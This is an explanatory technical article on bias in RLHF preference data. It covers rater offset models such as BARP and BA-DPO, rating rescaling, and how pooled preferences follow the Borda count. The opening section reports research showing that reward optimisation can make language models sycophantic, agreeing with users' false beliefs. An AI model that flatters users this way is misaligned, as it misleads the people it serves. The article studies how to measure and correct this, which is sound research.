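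When training is weak, the group of responses with the higher average reward becomes more common. Stronger training gives more weight to rare responses with very high rewards, so the other group can gain instead. Suppose every agreeing response gets a reward of 1, while 10% of corrections get 5 and the rest get 0. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.5. At a training strength of β = 0.2, the average of e^{βr} is also higher for agreement (1.22) than for corrections (1.17), so sycophancy rises. At β = 1, the average is 2.7 for agreement and 15.7 for corrections, so sycophancy falls.

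Best-of-n works in a similar way, but depends on a response's rank. With 16 samples, a response at the 95th percentile of reward is about seven times as likely to be chosen as it would be with a single sample, while one at the median is about 2,000 times less likely. A feature becomes more common if it is over-represented among the highest-scoring responses.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers also ran best-of-n with a different language model. As n grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average reward and decreased on the rest.

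This is good evidence that rewards shape behaviour, but the evidence that raters' preferences shape rewards is less direct, because the researchers didn't measure the preferences of the people who labelled the reward models' training data. They cite an earlier analysis of human preference data that found raters tend to favour responses matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. They also acknowledge that they used different instructions to produce the two sets of responses, so the reward models may partly have been responding to an encouraging tone. The three reward models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters.

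Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is stronger when the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses. PRISM's participants did both, whereas Community Alignment includes many prompts with responses shared across raters. Comparing reward models trained on the two datasets might offer a first test of the conjecture, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

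The paper also derives the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts (1/β) log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of agreeing responses whenever this amount is positive. If bias adds a constant b to the reward of every agreeing response, and the two sets of responses would otherwise have the same distribution of rewards, the correction subtracts exactly b. In other cases it may remove only part of the bias. Suppose responses that correct the user deserve 1 point more than agreeing ones, but bias adds 1.5 points to agreeing responses, leaving them 0.5 ahead. If rewards don't otherwise vary, the method subtracts 0.5 and the policy stays as sycophantic as the starting model, whereas training on the true reward would have made it less sycophantic. The researchers have not tested their formula in training, and using it requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

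### A hypothesis about raters' working conditions

A bias can also change over time. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that raters under sustained stress or distress at work may come to favour replies that offer immediate, unconditional validation, especially when a prompt concerns distress or loneliness. They set out a plan for testing this hypothesis, but say there is no direct evidence yet that this has happened to raters who compare responses. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers repeatedly see violent or abusive material.

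Their calculation shows how a modest change in raters' choices could matter. It assumes, for illustration, that 20% of labels come from strained raters and that strain raises the chance of choosing the validating reply by 15 percentage points. Nobody has measured either figure. Under these assumptions, the overall chance rises by 3 points. A rise from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the fitted reward gap, and with λ = 0.1, policy training would multiply the odds of the validating reply by 3.3.

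Raters who work for the same vendor may also be under strain at the same time, so their errors may be correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, their labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. In this model, correlation makes the bias harder to estimate but doesn't change its average, which is 3 points whether or not the raters are independent. Checking whether raters agree with one another wouldn't catch the bias, because raters who share it agree.

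The most direct test would track whether the same rater's preferences change after more exposure to disturbing material. That requires rater identities, timestamps and work histories, which only the companies and their vendors are likely to have. Outsiders can check whether a model's replies are unusually validating on distressing prompts but not on neutral ones. A positive result would be ambiguous, though, because the developer may have made the model warm on purpose.

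## Estimating each rater's bias and subtracting it

When a dataset records who made each comparison, a ranking method can estimate how strongly each rater favours a group and subtract that bias. BARP (Bias-Aware Ranker from Pairwise comparisons) does this by adding one parameter per rater to the Bradley-Terry model. Antonio Ferrara and four co-authors published it in 2024, and Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), reprints the study.

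### How BARP works

Let t_i be the true score of item i, and let g_i be 1 if the item belongs to a marked group, such as women, and 0 if it doesn't. Rater k has a group offset o_k, and the chance that this rater picks item i over item j is

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(t_i + o_k g_i) - (t_j + o_k g_j)]}}$$

As in the earlier example, a rater with an offset of −1 picks a woman over an equally good man 27% of the time, and a rater with an offset of 1 does so 73% of the time. If both candidates are women, the offset appears on both sides and cancels. BARP therefore assumes that a biased rater judges two women as well as anyone else does. The offset can apply to either group, and users don't have to specify in advance which group is at a disadvantage.

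BARP looks for the scores and offsets that make the raters' choices most probable. It maximises the log-likelihood

$$\ell(t, o) = -\sum_{k} \sum_{(i,j) \in Q_k} \log\left(1 + e^{-[(t_i + o_k g_i) - (t_j + o_k g_j)]}\right)$$

where Q_k contains the pairs that rater k judged, with the winner written first. If every offset is zero, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry likelihood.

The algorithm starts with all scores and offsets at zero and alternates between two updates. It holds the offsets fixed while moving the scores in the direction that raises the likelihood, then holds the scores fixed and does the same for the offsets. The direction for each rater's offset depends on the number of mixed pairs in which the rater picked the woman, minus the number the current model predicts. For example, if a rater picked the woman in 20 of 50 mixed pairs and the model predicts 25, the offset moves down.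 If every pair is evenly matched, the offset settles at log(20/30), or −0.41, where the model predicts 20. The algorithm stops when further changes would barely raise the likelihood, or after 1,000 rounds.

With several attributes, each rater gets several offsets, and the model adds up those that apply. A rater with offsets of −0.5 for women and −0.3 for older candidates would underrate an older woman by 0.8. Some raters may be harsher on older women than this sum implies, so BARP can include an extra offset for that combination. Ferrara recommends adding one when experts expect discrimination against the combined group, or when a first fit gives its members an unusual distribution of scores. An attribute with q groups needs q − 1 offsets per rater, because only differences between groups affect the rater's choices.

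### Simulated raters and rival methods

Ferrara tested BARP on 100 simulated items, 70 in one group and 30 in the other, with both groups' true scores drawn from the same distribution. Fifty simulated raters each judged 100 random pairs, for 5,000 comparisons. Ferrara measured accuracy with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the estimated ranking orders every pair correctly and −1 if it reverses every pair.

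Accuracy fell for every method except BARP as the raters' average bias grew, and also when the average stayed at zero but raters became more extreme in both directions. BARP also gave the two groups roughly equal exposure, which is a group's average visibility, with higher positions counting more. In a run with offsets spread evenly between −5 and 5, its estimates had a mean squared error below 0.3, so they were typically off by about half a point.

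The simulation favoured BARP, because the raters made their choices according to its formula, but it still shows how the other methods fail. Plain Bradley-Terry and Rank Centrality ignore groups, so they ranked the underrated group too low. FA*IR, which re-orders a finished ranking to guarantee a minimum group share, recovered part of the lost accuracy when most raters were biased in the same direction. When raters had opposing biases, neither group was short of places near the top, so FA*IR left the ranking unchanged.

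CrowdBT does have a parameter for each rater, but it measures reliability. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, designed it for online workers who might answer carelessly. Rater k agrees with the true preference with probability η_k, so

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \eta_k\, \sigma(t_i - t_j) + (1 - \eta_k)\, \sigma(t_j - t_i)$$

where σ is the logistic function. A perfect rater has η = 1. At η = 0.5 the formula gives 50% for every pair, so the choices of someone who clicks at random have no influence on the scores. At η = 0 the method reverses the rater's choices, on the theory that the person is malicious or has misread the instructions.

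A single reliability figure, η, can't describe a group bias. For example, a rater who underrates women by 4 points picks a woman over a man who is 2 points worse only 12% of the time, which suggests η = 0. The same rater picks the better of two women who are 2 points apart 88% of the time, which suggests η = 1. In Ferrara's simulations, CrowdBT behaved like plain Bradley-Terry when the raters shared a bias. When they didn't share one, it mistook some extremely biased raters for adversaries.

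This is a more serious problem in preference data, where CrowdBT could treat raters with a minority taste as malicious. Suppose a dataset contains many prompts like the one about grief, and 70% of raters always choose the secular reply while 30% always choose the spiritual one. Chen and colleagues suggest initially assuming that every rater is reliable. The fit would then favour the secular replies and move the minority's η towards zero. With η near zero, their votes for spiritual replies would count as votes for secular ones.

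FactorBT comes closer to BARP, because it allows for particular causes of bias. In the original study, Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, were concerned with irrelevant influences such as an item's position on the screen or a page's background design. Their model assumes that rater k judges a pair on its merits with some probability h_k, and otherwise responds only to the irrelevant features:

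$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = h_k\, \sigma(t_i - t_j) + (1 - h_k)\, \sigma(x_{kij} \cdot w_k)$$

Here x_kij lists the irrelevant features of the comparison and w_k describes how the rater reacts to them. Ferrara used the item's group as the feature. A rater with a group offset always pays some attention to merit, but in FactorBT a biased rater sometimes ignores it completely. For example, a rater with an offset of −1 picks a woman over an equally good man 27% of the time. FactorBT can match that figure with a rater who judges on merit 54% of the time and otherwise always picks the man. But if the woman is 4 points better, the rater with the offset picks her 95% of the time, while FactorBT predicts 53%. In the simulations, FactorBT failed in the same two ways as CrowdBT.

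Ferrara also varied the amount of data and found that the total number of comparisons mattered most. For a fixed total, having fewer raters judge more pairs each was slightly better, because it made the estimate of each rater's offset more precise.

### Faces and law students

In the first real test, 4,091 crowdworkers each judged about 60 pairs of the face photographs described earlier. BARP estimated how much each worker over- or underrated men's ages relative to women's. The estimates formed a bell-shaped distribution centred near zero, which would mean that some workers saw men as older and others saw women as older, with little bias overall.

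Ferrara then checked the offsets against the recorded ages, which BARP had not used. Workers whom BARP identified as overrating men's ages made mistakes more often when the woman was older. In same-gender pairs, their errors were unrelated to the estimated offset, which supports the assumption that bias affects only mixed pairs. The first result is weaker evidence, because BARP calculates the offset from those same choices, and a worker who often picks the man will necessarily be wrong more often when the woman is older.

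Some of the spread between workers is also noise. If half of a worker's 60 pairs are mixed, the offset is estimated from about 30 choices. Even for an unbiased worker judging evenly matched faces, the estimate would typically be off by 0.37. A worker who chooses the same gender in every mixed pair gets an infinite offset. This is unlikely with 30 pairs, but with five evenly matched pairs it happens to an unbiased worker about 6% of the time.

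In the law-school test, Ferrara took 1,000 students from a US admissions survey and used three measures in place of human raters: the admission test, undergraduate grades and first-year law grades. Each measure supplied 10,000 pairwise comparisons, in which the student with the higher mark won. BARP's estimated offsets were close to zero for gender but larger for race, where all three had the same sign. Plain Bradley-Terry ranked white students systematically higher than non-white students, while BARP ranked the two groups more alike.

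Whether that is an improvement depends on what the ranking is for. Ferrara points out that unequal access to education may produce the gap in marks. If an admissions office wants to estimate what students could have achieved with equal schooling, part of the gap is a distortion and BARP moves the ranking in the right direction. If it wants to know who is best prepared now, the gap may be real, in which case BARP hides it. The comparisons fit both interpretations of the gap equally well.

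### Why comparisons can't reveal the average bias

Add a constant c to the true score of every woman, and subtract c from every rater's offset. A woman's perceived score is then

$$(t_i + c) + (o_k - c) = t_i + o_k$$

which is what it was before. Men's scores haven't changed either. Every predicted choice is therefore the same and so is the likelihood, whatever the value of c. The table gives two explanations of the same choices between an average woman and an average man.

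| | Women's true scores relative to men's | Rater 1's offset | Rater 2's offset | Rater 1 picks the woman | Rater 2 picks the woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters are biased | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 18% | 38% |
| The groups differ | −1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 18% | 38% |

Rater 2 is 1 point more favourable to women than rater 1 in both rows, so we can work out the difference between the raters from the comparisons, but not their average offset, which is −1 in the first row and 0 in the second. The two rows lead to different rankings, with women 1 point lower in the second.

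Ferrara uses the equal-groups assumption to choose among the equally good solutions, but the likelihood that BARP maximises doesn't enforce that assumption. The solution the algorithm reaches therefore depends on its starting values and step sizes. If every woman's score starts 1 point higher and every offset 1 point lower, the predictions stay the same, and so do the updates. Women then finish 1 point higher relative to men than they would have otherwise. Ferrara starts everything at zero but mentions random starting values as an alternative, which wouldn't harm the fit but would distort the gap between the groups.

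Imposing the assumption directly is more reliable. After fitting the model, the analyst shifts the women's scores until their average equals the men's, and shifts every rater's offset by the opposite amount. Some error remains even if the assumption is true of the wider population, because with 30 women and 70 men, chance alone will typically separate the two averages by about 0.2 standard deviations.

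This last shift is the same for every woman, so anyone can make it without knowing who the raters were. Rater identities instead help correct for disagreement between raters. In the earlier example, half the raters overrated a group by 2 and half underrated it by 2, and a plain Bradley-Terry fit shrank a true gap of 2 to 1.05. BARP estimates each rater's bias separately, so it can use the fact that one half picks the better item 98% of the time and the other half 50%. If the average offset is set to zero, BARP recovers the full gap of 2.

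The same ambiguity affects the photographs. In the 2026 re-analysis described earlier, Ahnert and colleagues, including Ferrara, first corrected the data because many of the age and gender labels were wrong. They estimated age and gender from each picture with an image classifier, looked up the birth dates of the actors named in the captions, and discarded pictures where the two sources disagreed by too much, which left 6,123. They then matched the men and women by age and found that raters did share a bias toward underestimating women's ages.

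An average offset near zero in the original analysis doesn't contradict this. If the women pictured are younger and raters also underestimate their ages, both effects lower women's perceived scores. BARP can fit the whole difference as true age, leaving offsets that average zero. Errors in the age labels don't explain the average, because BARP didn't use the ages. Ahnert and colleagues could separate the two effects because they had dates of birth. BARP's average offset was not evidence for the original conclusion, but that conclusion may not have been far wrong, since the shared bias they found was much smaller than the one in their simulations.

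### Rater offsets in a reward model

BARP can't run on ordinary reward data as it stands, because it gives every item a score of its own and each response appears in only about one comparison. The offsets can be kept if a neural network supplies the scores. Let g(x, y) be 1 if response y has some attribute, such as a bulleted list, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$P_k(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + o_k\,[g(x,y_1) - g(x,y_2)]\big)$$

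The developer fits the reward r and the offsets together, then uses only r. In the notation of the previous section, the fit estimates one component of each rater's bias weights v.

Adding c · g(x, y) to the reward and subtracting c from every offset again leaves every prediction unchanged. In the earlier example, raters picked the response with a list 62% of the time. This could mean that lists are worth 0.5 to readers and the average offset is zero, or that lists are worth nothing and the average offset is 0.5. Both explanations fit the labels equally well, but the policy learns to write lists only under the first reward model.

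Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, proved this for a closely related method. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

as the reward, where π is the policy's probability for the response and λ is the penalty strength, as before. BA-DPO adds the rater's offset to the difference between two such rewards. The theorem concerns a pool of raters who are linked by shared work, two raters being linked if they both judged at least one pair in which only one response has the attribute. If links connect the whole pool, the labels determine the difference between any two raters' offsets, but never the average.

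PRISM participants each judged responses only to their own prompts, so no two of them judged the same pair. If the reward could take any value for any response, we couldn't tell from PRISM which of two raters likes lists more, because one might have asked questions that were better answered with a list. A real reward model can still compare the raters, but only by assuming that a list improves a response about as much on one person's prompts as on another's. *ResponseRank* (2025) similarly argues that, for reward models in general, the rewards of items or features are comparable only if similar training comparisons connect them. Datasets in which raters share pairs, such as Community Alignment, are better suited to estimating offsets.

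#### A test with planted biases

To measure how much bias BA-DPO removes, Ferrara and colleagues needed data with a known bias. They took an existing set of prompts and responses and signed each response with a first name that suggested both a gender and a race. Sixty simulated raters then voted, four per pair of responses, with average biases of about 1 each in favour of women's names and names associated with Black people. All three classes of rater leaned the same way on gender, but one class leaned the opposite way on race. The table gives the probability that each model signs with a favoured name, for models with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters.

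| Model | Name | Starting model | After DPO | After BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Woman's | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% |
| 0.5 billion | Black-associated | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% |
| 8 billion | Woman's | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% |
| 8 billion | Black-associated | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% |

BA-DPO removed between 81% and 95% of the shift that DPO caused, and a separate reward model scored its responses about as high as DPO's. The last column comes from a version with a single offset per attribute for the whole pool, which needs no rater identities. A version with an offset for each rater gave almost the same policies, which is encouraging for developers who have only anonymous labels. The policy has no input identifying the rater, so it can learn the raters' average bias but not how each rater differs from it.

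Individual offsets did describe the raters better than a single offset. The estimates correlated with the planted biases at 0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race, while a single offset predicted the votes of the dissenting class on race no better than chance. The single offset was also too small. The raters' average bias on race was 1.13, but the small model learned an offset of only 0.62 to 0.68 because their votes partly cancelled, and some of the remaining bias stayed in the policy.

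Giving each rater a separate free offset slows learning of the average offset, because each one changes only when that rater's comparisons come up. With 60 raters, the average moves 60 times more slowly under gradient descent than a single shared parameter would, and the policy can absorb the bias in the meantime. Ferrara and colleagues avoid this by modeling each rater's offset as a shared average plus a deviation for that rater.

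None of this resolves the ambiguity about c. Training began with all offsets at zero, and the offsets absorbed most of the shared bias, so the policy kept roughly the starting model's rate of signing with each kind of name. That was the right outcome here because the starting model was nearly balanced, but a starting model that signed 80% of its responses with men's names would have stayed near 80%.

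#### A test with real raters

MultiPref is a public dataset that identifies its 227 raters. After removing ties, Ferrara and colleagues had 30,847 judgments of 10,461 pairs of responses. They counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. DPO made the small model's answers 96 tokens (short pieces of text, such as words or parts of words) longer and the larger model's 68 tokens longer. BA-DPO removed about half of the increase.

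There is no planted bias to compare this with, and a longer answer is sometimes better, so the researchers checked how well each policy's implied reward predicted the raters' choices. In the small model, DPO's accuracy was 13 percentage points higher when the two responses differed in length than when they didn't, which suggests that the policy had learned to rely on length. With BA-DPO, the difference was at most 2 points. In the larger model, the difference was about 9 points with DPO and between 3 and 5 with BA-DPO. This is good evidence that less of the raters' preference for length reached the policy, but it can't establish how much of that preference was a mistake.

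BA-DPO removes only the biases that a developer declares. In the experiment with names, declaring one attribute removed only part of its bias and left the other attribute's bias in the policy. All the experiments used DPO. Ferrara and colleagues point out that the offset could also be used to train an ordinary reward model, since it is added to the reward, but they did not test this.

### What could fix the constant

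The developer has to choose c on some basis other than the raters' choices. The developer could keep the starting model's rate or aim for a target rate. For names, an obvious target is to use each group's names half the time. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice "a normative decision". They also suggest collecting a small set of judgments from people known to be unbiased. This would work, but the developer would need a way to identify those people.

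For dialect bias, the data could include pairs that express the same content in two dialects. If a reply in African American English is as accurate and helpful as its counterpart in standard English, the two have equal true rewards, so any systematic preference between them is an offset. Suppose the African American English version wins 35% of these comparisons. The offset is then log(35/65), or −0.62, and 400 comparisons would be enough to estimate it to within about 0.2. If raters differ a lot, the developer needs to estimate their offsets separately and then average them, because a single offset would be too small, as it was for race. The translation must also preserve the quality of the reply. If a clumsy translation loses some comparisons because it is worse, the developer would mistake those losses for bias.

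When the attribute is a matter of style, the same approach measures any real benefit of the style along with the bias. If two answers have the same wording but one is laid out as a list, raters may prefer the list partly because it is easier to read. An experiment could measure part of that benefit separately, for example by testing whether readers find information faster in the list. Length bias is even harder to isolate, because an answer can't become much longer without adding content or padding.

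A developer can't vary a reply's political slant while holding its content fixed, because changing the slant changes what the reply asserts. If raters prefer replies that support a higher minimum wage, the developer can't use matched pairs to tell whether that preference is bias or a considered view about which reply is better. The developer could still decide that both sides should appear equally often, but that would be a policy about balance, not an estimate of a true reward.

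Collecting a different kind of label from the same raters doesn't help either, though it solves a similar problem in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026). The reward models in that paper give each response an average reward and a spread. Multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same positive number leaves every preference probability unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine them. Adding two kinds of labels on single responses, each recording whether a response passes a certain threshold, makes the solution unique. But if raters underrate a dialect in comparisons, they will presumably underrate it in single ratings too. Those ratings would contain r + o_k, and adding the constant to one term while subtracting it from the other would still leave the sum unchanged.

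Estimating position bias doesn't require an outside anchor. If a rater tends to choose whichever response appears first, and the order is random, the same kind of response appears first in some pairs and second in others. The reward model scores each response without its position, so it can't learn this bias as quality. Adding an offset for position is therefore a safe use of this method for reward models, even if all raters share the bias.

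### Rescaling each rater's ratings

Raters can also differ in how they use a rating scale. On PRISM's 1-to-100 slider, one person may put most responses between 40 and 60 while another uses the whole range. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this after a reward model has been trained. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, and it assumes that rater k's rating of a response is

$$a_k\, r(x, y) + b_k + \text{noise}$$

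The slope a_k is the number of rating points the rater adds for each point of reward. The baseline b_k is the rating for a response with a reward of zero, so it is high for a generous rater. Unlike a group offset, the baseline applies to every response.

Raj first trains one reward model on pooled labels. For each rater, a simple regression of ratings on rewards then gives an initial slope and baseline. These are unreliable for someone with few ratings, so PEBS pulls them towards the average for all raters:

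$$\text{final estimate} = \omega_k \times \text{own estimate} + (1 - \omega_k) \times \text{average}, \qquad \omega_k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_k}$$

τ² measures how much raters really differ, and V_k is the uncertainty of the rater's own estimate. If the two are equal, the final estimate is halfway between the rater's own value and the average. As a rater gives more ratings, V_k falls and the rater's own value counts for more. BARP's offsets, which came from about 30 mixed pairs each, might also improve if they were pulled toward their average in this way.

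On held-out ratings from 1,394 PRISM participants, PEBS reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 to 23.3 points (8.58%) compared with using one slope and baseline for everyone. Using each rater's own estimates without shrinkage reduced it by 7.02%. PEBS's improvement fell to 5.88% when Raj tested it on whole conversations not used for fitting. PEBS needs at least five ratings from a rater before it does better than the common slope and baseline.

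The correction can improve predictions of ratings without improving choices between responses. If a_k is positive, multiplying every reward by a_k and adding b_k leaves the order of the responses unchanged. It therefore can't change which response best-of-n selects, or the pair accuracy, which is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Raj proved this and confirmed it on PRISM, where pair accuracy was 68.34% with and without PEBS. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative a_k, but this didn't affect the result.

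Most of the improvement comes from adjusting for each rater's baseline, which is unnecessary for pairwise comparisons because the baseline cancels when the same person rates both responses. Adjusting only the baselines reduced the error by 7.46%. On MultiPref, where raters gave their preferences on a five-point scale, Raj's formula predicted an improvement of 17.96%, but the actual improvement was 0.47%. Raj attributes the mismatch to the method's assumption of continuous, roughly bell-shaped variation.

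PEBS can still affect policy training, which depends on the size of rewards as well as their order. Raj reports a trial in which training on uncorrected rewards broke down once the policy moved far from the starting model, while training on corrected rewards did not. For any one rater, though, the correction affects the ideal policy only as a change in λ would. Doubling the slope has the same effect as halving λ, and the baseline has no effect.

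Raj also tested whether a rater's background could replace the individual estimates, by comparing slopes and baselines with age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. After correction for multiple tests, the only association left was between gender and the baseline, and gender explained just 1.8% of the variation. A developer who knows only a PRISM rater's demographic group therefore can't predict much about how that person uses the slider. But this result is little evidence about which responses people like, because a religious rater and a secular one can have the same slope and baseline and still choose opposite replies to the grieving user.

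## When groups of raters prefer different answers

The religious and secular raters prefer different replies to the grieving user. Each group's preferences can follow a Bradley-Terry model with its own rewards, but the two groups share no true order for a method to recover. Pooling their labels still produces a single order, which may not be a compromise anybody would choose.

As with raters who have different offsets, a mixture of such groups usually doesn't follow a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose half the raters give responses A, B and C rewards of 0, 2 and 4, while the other half are indifferent. In the pooled labels, B beats A 69% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.80, and C beats B equally often. Gaps add up in a Bradley-Terry model, so C should lead A by 1.60 and win 83% of their comparisons. It actually wins 74%, so no three scores can reproduce all three win rates.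 Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give a general proof that such mixtures exist.

### Pooled fitting and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what order pooled fitting produces. They call anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context". This includes the rater's identity, mood and instructions. They proved that with hidden context, a Bradley-Terry fit orders responses by the Borda count, or average win rate:

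$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{b} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

Here N is the number of responses. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the responses, and a model that can represent any set of scores.

The reason is the same as in the example of the three essays, where fitting stopped once every essay's predicted wins matched its actual wins. At the best fit,

$$\sum_{b} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}} = \sum_{b} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

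The left side rises with r_a, so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. This holds even when the scores can't reproduce the individual win rates.

A win rate measures how often raters prefer a response, but it is a poor measure of how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including this information raises a reply's value by 5 points for the 20% of users with low incomes and lowers it by 1 point for everyone else. The average value rises by 0.2 points, but a reply with the information wins only 41% of comparisons against one without it, and the pooled reward model scores it 0.35 lower.

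Low-income students already choose the information 99% of the time, so doubling its value to them would hardly change the labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this insensitivity can also be useful, because it stops a few people with extreme preferences from dominating the result.

Pooled fitting sometimes ranks responses in the same order as their average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this happens if raters' deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response, apart from some unusual distributions. The Pell Grant reply breaks this condition because it divides users much more than an ordinary reply does. Pooled fitting can get the order wrong even when a majority favours the response with the higher average in every pair, because the Borda count also depends on the size of each majority.

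A known weakness of the Borda count, an old voting rule, is that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. A rater who wants one response to come first can vote against its closest rival in every comparison, even when the rater likes the other response less.

### A summary that no group strongly wants

Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups of raters. Group A strongly prefers long summaries, group B strongly prefers short ones, and group C slightly prefers medium ones. The last column shows each length's average chance of beating the other two.

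| Summary | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average reward | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest win rate. Against a short summary, a medium one wins 73% of the votes from groups A and C and 5% of the votes from group B, or just over half of all votes. The weaker preferences of groups A and C together slightly outweigh group B's strong preference for short summaries.

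The pooled gap is only 0.013, but best-of-n picks the highest-scoring summary however small its lead, so it would always choose a medium summary if one were available. If the starting model writes all three lengths equally often, policy training with λ = 0.1 would make medium summaries 1.14 times as likely as each alternative. Training on the average reward would instead make short and long summaries each 28 times as likely as medium ones. The pooled win rates in this example happen to fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so checking the fit wouldn't reveal the disagreement between groups.

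*A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) has a similar example, in which two people like their coffee at different temperatures. A model trained on their pooled choices serves lukewarm coffee, which neither enjoys. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this kind of loss as distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility. If we take the rewards in the table as utilities, a policy that always writes medium summaries has a distortion of 1.33.

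The Borda count also depends on which alternatives raters see. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half the raters give responses X, Y and Z rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. Y has the highest average reward. Pooled fitting ranks Y first if Z makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but X first if Z makes up 4%. X beats Z 57% of the time and Y beats Z 52% of the time, so X gains more when Z appears more often. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this effect.

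To see how common this is, Shirali and colleagues estimated each group's rewards from its answers to 1,519 questions in 19 Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer option appeared as an alternative could change the Borda order in 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option in 136. In half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some options to others was enough to change the order. In one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count ranked the third of the four options first, but "not at all likely" had the highest average reward.

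These figures assume a model of how people choose between survey options, and chatbot replies may divide people less than political surveys do. But the same problem can arise in reward data, where the replies being compared come from whichever language models the developer sampled. Replacing one of those models could change which replies get the highest reward, even if the raters' preferences stayed the same.

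### What rater identities add

Changing the fitting method can't solve the problem if the labels are anonymous. In the table, two pools of raters produce the same anonymous labels for responses X and Y but have opposite average preferences.

| | United pool | Divided pool |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' preferences | Everyone favours X by 0.41 | 80% favour X by 1.10, 20% favour Y by 8 |
| X wins | 60% | 60% |
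| Average gap in favour of X | 0.41 | −0.72 |
| One rater, asked twice, picks X both times | 36% | 45% |

Shirali and colleagues proved that no method using anonymous labels can reliably rank responses by average reward even slightly better than chance. They start with any pool of raters, add indifferent raters, and scale up the original raters' rewards to keep the average the same. As the original raters become rarer and their preferences more extreme, the labels approach coin flips. Pools with different average rankings then produce nearly the same labels, so no method can work for every pool.

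This doesn't contradict the proof about two types of rater that Fang and colleagues cite. That proof assumes a fixed number of types and data on every pair, whereas Shirali and colleagues require a method that works for any pool of raters with limited data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites another negative result, that finite pairwise data can't identify the mix of preferences and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Such a ranking shows which choices came from the same person. Developers lose that information when they split the ranking into separate pairs.

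#### Two labels from the same person

The last row of the table suggests a remedy. If a developer knows which two labels came from the same person, the labels show how much raters differ. Write m for the average gap between two responses and V for the variance of that gap across raters. The pooled win rate is then approximately

$$\sigma(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(m)\,V$$

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Ordinary fitting leaves out the second term. Shirali and colleagues estimate V by training a second model to predict pairs of labels from the same person. Those labels can come from different prompts, because the trained model can then estimate how often one person would make the same choice twice.

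In a simulation of three groups with different favourite responses, DPO favoured the middle group's choice, although responses on either side of it had a higher average reward. DPO with this correction favoured those responses instead. The correction is only partial because V measures how much raters differ, not which side has the stronger preferences. In the divided pool, all the raters with strong preferences favour Y.

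#### Labels from every group

With one label from each group for every pair, a developer can recover the average reward exactly, given enough data. Shirali and colleagues keep only the pairs on which all the groups agree. Among these,

$$P(\text{all pick } y_1 \mid \text{all agree}) = \sigma\big(K \times \text{average gap}\big)$$

where K is the number of groups. The formula works because multiplying the groups' odds adds up their reward gaps. In the summary example, all three groups choose the short summary over the medium one 6.9% of the time, and all choose the medium one 2.5% of the time. The short summary therefore wins 73% of the unanimous votes, which corresponds to a gap of 1, or three times the average gap of 0.33.

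In this example, the method discards 91% of the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three groups, any loss of this kind that trains the policy directly and reaches the right answer must ignore pairs on which raters disagree. A developer who wants to use all the labels can train a separate reward model for each group and average their rewards.

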